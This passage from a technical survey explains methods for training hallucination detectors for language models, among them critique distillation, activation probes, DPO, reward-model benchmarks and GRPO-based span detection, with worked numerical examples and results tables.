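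Some of those 1.9 points may come from the filter rather than the critiques. On WiCE, the benchmark's set of Wikipedia claims, training on plain labels lowered the score slightly, from 65.1 to 64.6, while training with critiques raised it to 71.7. Xie and colleagues suspect that some training datasets label a claim as factual when the document supports only part of it. The teacher would often disagree with such labels, and the filter would then remove them. Separating the two effects would require training on the filtered labels without the critiques.

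Another way to get a critique that matches the label is to give the teacher the label in advance. Wang, Chern and colleagues (2024) did this in *HALU-J* for a detector that judges a claim against several pieces of evidence, many of them useless. They started with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with a piece of evidence. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote more paragraphs, some on the same subject but irrelevant to the claim and others meant to mislead. It also wrote the critiques, with the correct label in its prompt. Each critique sorts the evidence by relevance, discusses the useful pieces and ends with a verdict.

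One test claim is that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea. Before Wang and colleagues trained it, Mistral-7B wrote that narrow straits connect the two seas but still classified the claim as true. After training, it selected the paragraph about the straits over those on film careers and the history of the Aegean, and correctly classified the claim as false.

Training on critiques raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 78% to 90%, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. A further round of training on preference pairs raised it to 91%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the misleading paragraphs in both the training and test sets, so the trained model may have learned to recognize their style. On four tests from other sources, it scored 0 to 8 points higher than the original Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o did better on all four. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a version trained on labels alone, so their results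 do not show how much the critiques contributed.

Both ways of matching critiques to labels have drawbacks. FENCE's filter left 22.8% of the training examples without a critique. The teacher disagreed with the human annotators on these examples, which probably include many of the hardest cases. Giving the teacher the label keeps those cases, but the teacher will also write plausible arguments for wrong labels.

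### Filtered explanations

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, filtered their training data more strictly. They used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They started with 35,554 document-claim pairs from public datasets that already had labels, many of them synthetic.

1. The teacher writes out its reasoning, a short explanation for the user and a verdict.
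2. A program drops the example if the verdict differs from the dataset's label. This removed 14,258 examples.
3. The program measures the probability that the untrained student gives to the correct label, with and without the explanation. It drops the example if the explanation does not raise that probability. This removed another 4,363.
4. To keep the data varied, the program sorts the examples into ten groups by meaning and takes the most central one from each. It keeps an example only if showing it to the student makes the correct label more probable for at least five of these ten. This removed another 5,004.
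5. The student learns to reproduce the reasoning, explanation and verdict for the 11,929 examples that remain.

The student then trains with reinforcement learning on 16,714 more examples. It earns one point each for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that leads an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict. When Si and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, to test the explanations instead, the explanations got worse, probably because a strong model can reach the correct verdict despite a bad explanation.

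Si and colleagues tested how much each part contributed. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding hallucinated claims and for finding sound ones.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Plain labels | 79.1 |
| Filtered explanations | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4 |
| Unfiltered explanations, then reinforcement learning | 81.2 |
| Filtered explanations, then reinforcement learning | 86.4 |

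The full method scores 7.3 points higher than training on plain labels, but much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning. Filtered explanations added 3.5 points over plain labels, and 3.0 points when reinforcement learning followed. Reinforcement learning alone scored 83.4, but training on unfiltered explanations first lowered the score to 81.2. As with FENCE, some of the benefit of the explanations may come from the filter, because the student trained on plain labels learned from all the labels, including any wrong ones.

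FaithLens's explanations are also useful to users, who can check them. Three students compared 120 of them with GPT-4o's. They judged FaithLens's explanation more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o's explanations were slightly more readable.

FaithLens's score of 86.4 is an average over twelve datasets: a cleaned version of the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, plus HoVer, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On the same tests, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, GPT-4.1 83.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.6 and o3 82.1. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied on average, though GPT-5.2 does better on seven of the twelve datasets. Running 1,200 checks costs about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. These results date from December 2025, so they do not include general-purpose models released in 2026.

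These scores cannot be compared with those of FENCE because both the measure and the labels changed. The cleaning dealt with the 9.1% of the original examples that were ambiguous and the 6.6% that had wrong labels. A 7B version of MiniCheck scores 77.4 on the original leaderboard, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, and 80.7 in the tests by Si and colleagues.

### Labels from a model with web search

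The detectors described so far check a claim against a supplied document. When there is no document, the teacher can search the web for evidence instead. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, used Llama-3-8B as both teacher and student. The model wrote long answers to factual questions, split them into single claims, searched Google for each claim and judged whether the results supported it. The student then learned to judge the claims without search.

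Qin and colleagues compared several detectors by balanced accuracy. Asking the model whether a claim was true gave 69.9, and asking it to reason first gave 74.9. Fine-tuning on the labels gave 76.1, and adding the teacher's reasons to the training data gave 77.5. The student model wrote its verdict before its reason, so the gain from adding reasons must come from what it learned in training.

Their full method, RATE-FT, reached 79.6 by adding a second task. The teacher turns each claim into a question, and the student learns to answer it correctly. For a false claim, the correct answer comes from the teacher's explanation of the search results. Adding paraphrased claims instead gave only 76.8, so extra training data alone does not explain the gain. The question task may work partly by teaching the student facts it lacked. RATE-FT also beat plain fine-tuning by about 3 points with three other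 models.

Some of what the student learns is specific to the training questions. Qin and colleagues also tested it on claims from biographies, where it scored 72.3 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on other biography claims raised the score to 78.2, but fine-tuning on the general questions raised it only to 74.7.

### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The activations may contain information about a statement's truth that does not appear in the text. A probe also needs very little extra compute because the model already computes its activations as it writes, so the probe can flag a false name or date as soon as the model produces it.

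Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. Several open models wrote long, detailed answers to questions on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude marked entities in each answer, such as names, dates and citations, and searched the web for evidence of each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information.

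The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b) for each token, where h holds the token's activations at a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. Early in training, every token takes the label of its whole span. Because a marked span is often longer than the error (in "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong), later training uses only the highest-scoring token in each span. One high score is then enough for a hallucinated span, while every token in a supported span must score low.

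This probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on answers by Llama-3.3-70B. A version that also adjusts a small set of parameters added to the model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached only 0.71, although it takes much more computation. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although they were trained only on labelled entities. Probes trained on one model's activations could detect hallucinations in other models' text too, so they do not depend entirely on features specific to one model's text.

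A probe can score well on held-out examples and still miss many hallucinations in use. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. One finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is hallucinated. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples in which Gemini had marked the claims. In use, the first probe marked the claims instead, and the activations came from a version of Gemma that had been trained further. Under those conditions, 85% of the claims the second probe flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

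The cut-off may account for some of the misses. Prasad and colleagues flagged claims with an estimated probability above 0.7, a value they had not tuned. A lower cut-off would catch more hallucinations but raise more false alarms. Their figures measure agreement with Gemini, which labelled both the training and the test examples. Similarly, the AUROC that Obeso and colleagues report for long answers measures agreement with Claude's labels, which matched a human annotator's in 84% of cases in a small check.

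### When a student can pass its teacher

A student that reproduced its teacher's labels perfectly would score as well as the teacher, but most students reproduce them imperfectly and score slightly lower. The student trained on FineSumFact scored 73.4, while its teacher scored 77.3. Oh and colleagues note that a student trained this way may not surpass its teacher.

A student model trained on a teacher model's labels can in principle become more accurate than the teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a teacher reads 100 summaries that each contain a wrong date, flags 80 and misses 20 with no pattern. A student that learns the general rule will flag every wrong date, because that rule best fits the labels. But if the 20 missed dates are all written in words, the student can learn that exception too, and more labels from the same teacher would only reinforce it.

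The students that outperformed their teachers also learned from another source. For FENCE, that source was human labels. Its teacher, Llama-3-70B, scored 72.6 on LLM-AggreFact. The student scored 71.8 when trained on human labels alone and 73.7 when also trained on the teacher's critiques, so it needed both to outperform the teacher.

FaithLens outscored its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, only after reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 84.4, while FaithLens scored 82.6 when trained only on the teacher's filtered explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded FaithLens for matching the datasets' labels instead of the teacher's, and its score rose to 86.4.

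Web search works in a similar way. Qin and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, so the student's gains came from the search results behind the labels rather than from a more capable teacher. Such a student can outperform its teacher when the teacher has no search, but it will still miss many false claims about facts it never learned, which a teacher with search could look up.

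## Detectors trained on pairs of true and false answers

Labels and critiques each apply to one statement, while a preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt. When the preferred answer is true and the other contains a hallucination, a detector can learn from the pair what distinguishes them. For the bridge that opened in 1932, the two answers might be "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923". These differ only in the year, so a model can't learn to prefer the first from its length, tone or grammar.

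### From a comparison to a loss

Training on pairs requires a rule that connects scores with preferences. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. A reward model learns its scores by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l) over many pairs, where w stands for the preferred answer (the winner) and l for the rejected one (the loser).

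DPO uses the same rule without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning from preferences usually looks for a model π that earns high scores without moving far from a starting model, π_ref. It maximizes the average score minus β times a measure of the distance between the two models.
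2. The best solution has a known form, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.
3. Solving this for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. This matters because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is expensive even to estimate.

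The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]).

The expression in square brackets is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "It opened in 1932" by 2 and lowered that of "It opened in 1923" by 3. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. At the start of training, the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

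The next update raises the log-probability of the true answer and lowers that of the false one, each in proportion to β × σ(−0.5) = 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. If the two log-probabilities could change independently, a step of size 1 would widen the margin from 5 to 5.076 and reduce the loss from 0.474 to 0.471. In practice, both depend on the same parameters, so they do not change by exactly these amounts.

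The factor 0.38 is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. If the model ranked the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −5, the factor would be 0.62 and the update would be correspondingly larger. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

A detector has to decide whether an answer is false, but comparing two answers does not determine whether either one is false. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so scores of 4 and 2 fit a preference exactly as well as scores of −1 and −3. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma and allow the constant to differ between prompts.

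That freedom is a problem when a detector handles many prompts. Suppose the true and false answers to one question score 4 and 2, and those to another score −1 and −3. The model orders both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Yet no single cut-off separates the true answers from the false ones, because the false answer that scores 2 ranks above the true answer that scores −1. The true answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a true answer with a false one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

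Common ways of fixing the constant do not supply a threshold between true and false answers. Some projects shift a reward model's scores so that they average zero for each prompt, but if every answer to a prompt is false, some will still score above zero. DPO fixes the constant by requiring the model's probabilities to add up to 1. A DPO score of zero then means that an answer is as probable as it was before training, not that it is on the border between true and false.

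Labels supply a threshold. Suppose the loss is −log σ(s) for a true answer with score s and −log σ(−s) for a false one. The table compares this loss with the loss from the pair alone.

| Scores of the true and the false answer | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.13 | 2.15 |
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

All three rows fit the comparison equally well, but the last row fits the labels best, because zero lies between the two answers' scores. A ranking therefore needs at least a few labelled answers before it can serve as a detector, and more if the constant varies between prompts.

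An early reward model for hallucinations learned from labels rather than pairs. For M-HalDetect, a dataset first released in 2023, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten annotators mark the accurate and inaccurate parts of 16,000 image descriptions written by the model InstructBLIP. They then trained a copy of InstructBLIP to classify each sentence, and it reached an accuracy of 79.2% and an F1 of 78.4. They called it a reward model because its scores could be used to select the best of several descriptions.

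Gunjal and colleagues also adapted DPO to labelled passages. Their loss has the form in the last column of the table, with β log(π / π_ref) as the score. It does not need a second answer for comparison. They used it to train a generator and did not test it as a detector.

### How HaluCheck learns from pairs

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a detector called HaluCheck. They started from two small open models, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The training data came from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and HaluEval, a more general set. Both contain false answers designed to be convincing.

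One question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The true answer is cautious and begins with the caveat that the evidence is not conclusive. The designed false answer is that the treatment is critical to reducing the risk of metastasis in early-stage patients. An ordinary wrong answer, the kind a model produces when it fails, is that chemotherapy has no role.

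The training works as follows:

1. MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model described earlier, estimates the probability that the source text supports each false answer. It gives the designed answer about chemotherapy 43% and the ordinary one 24%. A higher figure means that the falsehood is harder to spot.
2. A program drops false answers below 25% and sorts the rest from lowest to highest.
3. Each false answer forms a pair with the true answer to the same question. The true answer is always the preferred one. There are 17,000 pairs, 9,000 from MedHallu and 8,000 from HaluEval.
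4. DPO trains the model on the pairs in order, with β = 0.1, so that it sees the easy falsehoods first. Researchers call this kind of ordering a curriculum.

In use, HaluCheck reads a source text, a question and an answer, and writes a verdict, but its training pairs apparently contain no verdicts. Pandit and colleagues describe the two halves of a pair sometimes as answers and sometimes as classes. If the halves were verdicts, always preferring "true" would teach the model to call every answer true, yet the trained models flag more answers on MedHallu than the original ones did. So HaluCheck seems to learn which answers to prefer, and its cut-off for calling an answer false comes from the original model and from side effects of training.

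### Better discrimination or more flags

The table shows results on held-out questions from both datasets. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, had no training on these pairs.

| Detector | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.108 | 0.494 | 0.366 | 0.466 |
| HaluCheck 1B | 0.664 | 0.527 | 0.611 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
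| HaluCheck 3B | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.772 | 0.862 | 0.867 |

The 1B model had the largest gain in F1, from 0.108 to 0.664 on MedHallu, but its accuracy rose only from 0.494 to 0.527. (The paper's text gives the F1 as 0.711, but its tables consistently give 0.664.) The published scores imply that about half of the test answers are hallucinated, and that the model flagged about 8% of all answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. A detector that flags every answer would score an F1 of about 0.67 on this test. Nearly all of the 1B model's gain therefore comes from flagging more answers, and on HaluEval it does worse than a detector that flags every answer.

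The 3B model learned to tell true answers from false ones on MedHallu. Its precision rose from 0.70 to 0.85, and its recall, calculated from the published F1 and precision, rose from about 0.39 to 0.69. Changing the cut-off alone usually raises one of these and lowers the other. On HaluEval the gain was much smaller, from 0.726 to 0.753, and recall fell slightly while precision rose.

Pandit and colleagues also tested the 3B model on three question sets it was not trained on. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.3% on DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, from 56.1% to 62.5% on CovidQA, and from 55.2% to 57.7% on PubMedQA. The mean rose from 54.6% to 59.2%, about level with the 58.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older general model. The gain was smallest on PubMedQA, which is surprising because MedHallu takes its questions from the same source. What the model learned may depend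 on how MedHallu's makers wrote the false answers.

Training on one dataset at a time gives further evidence that the skill is partly specific to the data:

| Training of the 3B model | MedHallu F1 | HaluEval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| MedHallu pairs only | 0.729 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval pairs only | 0.675 | 0.793 |
| Both, in random order | 0.694 | 0.631 |
| Both, easy pairs first | 0.759 | 0.753 |

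The model did worse on HaluEval after training on MedHallu alone, or on both sets in random order, than it had without training. The curriculum therefore accounts for the whole improvement on HaluEval, which is a large effect for a change in the order of examples. Pandit and colleagues report one figure for each condition, without repeated runs, so some of the effect may be due to chance.

On MedHallu, training with ordinary failed answers as the rejected ones produced about 70% of the gain that HaluCheck achieved with designed falsehoods. A 3B model trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.717, compared with 0.782 for HaluCheck and 0.566 without training.

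None of these experiments shows that comparing answers works better than labelling them. Each pair contains one answer known to be true and one known to be false, so the same data would provide 34,000 labelled answers for supervised fine-tuning, but Pandit and colleagues did not train a detector that way. Labels alone produced similar or larger gains on RAGTruth, and in the *HALU-J* experiments, adding preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by only one point.

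### Whether ordinary reward models notice factual errors

Many reward models already exist, because developers use them to train chatbots. They learn from general preferences, which reflect helpfulness, tone and layout as well as accuracy. If such a model reliably scored false answers lower than true ones, it could serve as a detector with little further training.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model barely distinguished a correct answer from a false one. The model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct one scored 4.48. The same text with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, scored 4.47. A longer version of the false text scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50% chance of being preferred to the short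 false one and a 46% chance of being preferred to the long one.

To test this more widely, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct answers to 183 chat prompts and then insert factual errors to make a second version of each. People checked both versions. Every answer came in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher, where chance is 50%.

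| Model | False answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| Tulu 13B, reward model | 12.6 | 54.3 | 87.6 |
| Tulu 13B, DPO | 22.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 |

The Skywork model detects four out of five errors when the true and false answers have the same style, but it scores the false answer higher two times out of three when that answer is more elaborate. Both facts and style affect its score, and style often has the larger effect.

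The two Tulu models were trained on the same preferences from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. One is an ordinary reward model, and the other is a chatbot trained with DPO, whose score is β log(π / π_ref). With style held equal, the DPO model detected far more errors. It also did better on three other preference datasets, by 6 to 15 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the comparison with the starting model, π_ref, because the scores were much worse without it. This suggests that a model like HaluCheck could also be used by reading its DPO scores directly instead of asking it for a verdict. Labels would still be needed to set a threshold.

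Newer reward models do better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test with 475 questions from real chatbot users. For each question, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is accurate, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the errors arose naturally, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Two language models rated the accuracy of every answer, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which both agreed.

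The Skywork model from the table above scored 69.9 on this test. Its successor of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6. Two general-purpose models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.7 and 75.5. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two collections of preferences. Models trained on one collection were better at detecting factual errors, while those trained on the other were better at judging safety and relevance.

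Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained the newer Skywork models on different data but kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They used 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million. People checked a small part of the data under strict rules, which required them to use a search engine for factual questions. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples.

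Some of the newer model's lead may not be real. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by looking for items that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. In one such item, the answer marked as better contains the false claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they found in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. A model that judged the answers by their quality would have disagreed more often. Land and Bikel suggest that it was trained on the test items or that its developers tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

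They also found that reward models consistently did slightly better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability would predict, and slightly worse on multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, such as maths problems. This fits the idea that models trained on general preferences learn style more thoroughly than truth.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the preferred answer in a pair is not always the more factual one, and corrects DPO by adding a true/false label to each answer. The method trains generators, but the same mismatch between preference and factuality would also mislead a detector trained on general preferences.

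Errors are even harder to detect in long answers, and their position matters. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted about one false statement per 1,000 tokens into one copy of each answer and similar true statements at the same points in another. The copies were otherwise identical, so a model could choose correctly only by detecting the errors.

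GPT-4o, prompted to judge between the copies, became less accurate as the answers grew longer and missed more errors in the middle than at either end. An 8B Skywork reward model lost less accuracy on longer answers but detected errors near the end most reliably. Huang and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from its training, because the two texts in a preference pair usually start with the same prompt and differ only later. If they are right, training on pairs with errors near the start of the answer might correct the bias, though they did not test this.

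The same benchmark shows how much a judge can depend on having answers to compare. For most of its tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one answer better than three others on overall quality, not just factual accuracy. GPT-4.1 picked the right answer 74.6% of the time when it saw all the candidates together. When it scored each one separately, it gave the right answer the highest score only 53.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The drop is partly due to ties, which counted as errors and were common when the judges scored answers separately. Even so, separate scoring is closer to how a detector normally works, with one answer at a time.

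## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct detection

A detector usually has to judge one answer at a time, but it can still learn from comparisons between its own verdicts. Reinforcement learning allows this because a program can score several of the detector's verdicts on the same text against human labels.

### How RL4HS learns

Su and colleagues call their method RL4HS, short for reinforcement learning for hallucination span detection. They trained the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the human-marked spans of RAGTruth. For each training text:

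1. A prompt gives the detector the source text and the response. It asks for numbered reasoning steps, followed by a list of the hallucinated passages.
2. The detector makes 16 attempts, which differ because it samples its words at random.
3. A program finds the listed passages in the response and computes their span-F1 against the annotators' spans. This is the reward. If the response has no hallucinations, an empty list earns the full reward of 1.
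4. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns the 16 rewards into advantages, which are positive for attempts that beat the group's average and negative for the rest.
5. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. This applies to the reasoning as well as the list.

RAGTruth contains no written reasoning to imitate, so Su and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and began with reinforcement learning.

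The reward depends only on the final list, so the model can earn it even when its reasoning is unsound. In one test, an overview included the claim that a restaurant offers catering, which its business record does not list. The untrained model accepted the claim, while the trained model flagged it. Much of the trained model's reasoning repeats that the claim might be a typing error, although Su and colleagues describe the reasoning as faithful. In another test, the record listed a comedy club's Friday hours as 18:00 to 23:00. The trained model misread 23:00 as 9 PM and flagged the correct statement that the club closes at 11 PM. Si and colleagues also reward their detector, FaithLens, for useful explanations, which should discourage such reasoning.

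### From rewards to an update

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project that trained a model to solve maths problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO avoids that cost by using the group's average reward as the expected one. If G attempts at one text earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

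Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the detector makes four attempts at the bridge example, in which annotators marked "1923" and "carries trams":

| Verdict | Reward (span-F1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "1923" and "carries trams" | 1.00 | +1.11 |
| "carries trams" | 0.87 | +0.78 |
| "in 1923" | 0.33 | −0.54 |
| Empty list | 0.00 | −1.36 |

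The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.40. The verdict "in 1923" locates a real error but gets a negative advantage because two other attempts did better. If the other three attempts had all been empty lists, the same verdict would have had an advantage of +1.73. A reward of 0.90 would have given the same advantage in that case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

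The update uses the ratio ρ of an attempt's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Training maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip keeps ρ within the given limits. RL4HS sets the upper limit at 1.28. Once a good attempt has become 28% more likely, the current group gives no reason to raise its probability further. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

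### Comparisons between verdicts

This method closely resembles learning from preferences. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) rewrites the advantage using only differences between pairs of rewards, so that the numerator becomes the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over the group. In a group of two, the better attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap, so the pair carries the same information as a preference pair. In larger groups, the sizes of the gaps also matter. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

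Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO and DPO share the same objective when rewards only mark outputs as right or wrong. Both raise the probability of good outputs relative to bad ones. DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, while GRPO compares the model's latest attempts. In their reasoning experiments, groups of two attempts achieved 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the total attempts and 21% of the training time. They did not test hallucination detectors, whose span-F1 rewards take many values rather than two.

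RL4HS ranks verdicts using labels rather than preferences between them. It also avoids the main weakness of training a detector on pairs of answers, which do not set a threshold between true and false. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one text has no effect in GRPO, just as in DPO. But GRPO compares complete verdicts here, and each one includes the decision whether to flag. For a text without hallucinations, an empty list ranks above every list that flags something, so the detector can learn when not to flag.

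### Why the detector learns to flag less

A span-F1 reward is easier to earn on a text without hallucinations, where the detector gets the full reward of 1 for returning an empty list. When a text contains a hallucination, the detector has to find the right words, and a small error in the boundaries can remove most of the reward.

The table shows how this biases training. In each group of four, two attempts return an empty list and two flag something. On the hallucinated text, one attempt flags the wrong passage and the other flags "in 1923".

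| Verdict | Reward, clean text | Advantage | Reward, hallucinated text | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Flags a passage | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Flags a passage | 0 | −1.00 | 0.33 | +1.73 |

The advantages of the empty lists add up to +2.00 on the clean text and −1.15 on the hallucinated one. Training on both texts therefore favours empty lists, even though half the texts contain a hallucination. If both flags on the hallucinated text had been exactly right, the two totals would have cancelled out. The bias comes from imprecise flags, which are common early in training.

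Su and colleagues found this bias in the untrained 7B model. On all three RAGTruth tasks, verdicts of "no hallucination" had a higher average advantage than verdicts that flagged a hallucination. Su and colleagues had given hallucinated and clean texts equal weight in training, so the mix of texts was not the cause. As GRPO training went on, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

Su and colleagues multiply the advantages on clean texts by a factor α, which they set to 0.5 after trying values on a validation set. They call this class-aware policy optimization. In the example, it reduces the total for empty lists on the clean text from +2.00 to +1.00, slightly less than the opposing total of 1.15 on the hallucinated text. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list would not have the same effect. With a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, the clean text's rewards would be 0.5, 0.5, 0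 and 0, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward for empty lists would take effect. With that reward at 0.5, the detector's span-F1 was 54.7, compared with 54.2 for ordinary GRPO and 55.9 for class-aware scaling.

Dong and colleagues object that scaling advantages after normalization is mathematically unsound, because the advantages in a group may no longer average zero. The objection holds if the scaling factor, α, differs between attempts at the same text. But Su and colleagues describe α as depending on whether the text is clean, so all the attempts in a group have the same factor and their advantages still average zero.

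### How much reinforcement learning adds

The table shows results for the 7B model on the RAGTruth test set, averaged over the three tasks. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the original model, not from the fine-tuned one.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 16.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
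| GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| GRPO with class-aware scaling | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels closes about 34 points of the 40-point gap between the untrained model and the best one. GRPO scores 4 points higher than fine-tuning, entirely through better precision. Class-aware scaling then raises recall by 4 points and lowers precision by 2. The full method's lead over fine-tuning is smaller for the 14B model, with scores of 58.3 and 55.4.

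The benefit of class-aware scaling is less certain than the averages suggest. It raised the score on business overviews from 56.3 to 60.4, a large gain compared with the reported standard deviations of 0.5 or less. The score on summaries did not improve, and the score on answers to questions rose by 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 4.4.

The gain over fine-tuning may come from reasoning, from the reward, or from both, because the fine-tuned detector writes its list directly while the other two reason first. Dong and colleagues partially checked this with a newer 4B model. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by another model, and GRPO then raised its span-F1 only from 58.7 to 60.2. Class-aware scaling reached 60.4, about the same.

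In RL4HS, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning were about equally effective at training models to detect whether a response contains a hallucination. The 7B model's response-level F1 rose from 56.2 to 77.1 with either method, and the 14B model scored 77.9 after fine-tuning and 78.0 after reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore in locating errors, which is also what the reward measures.

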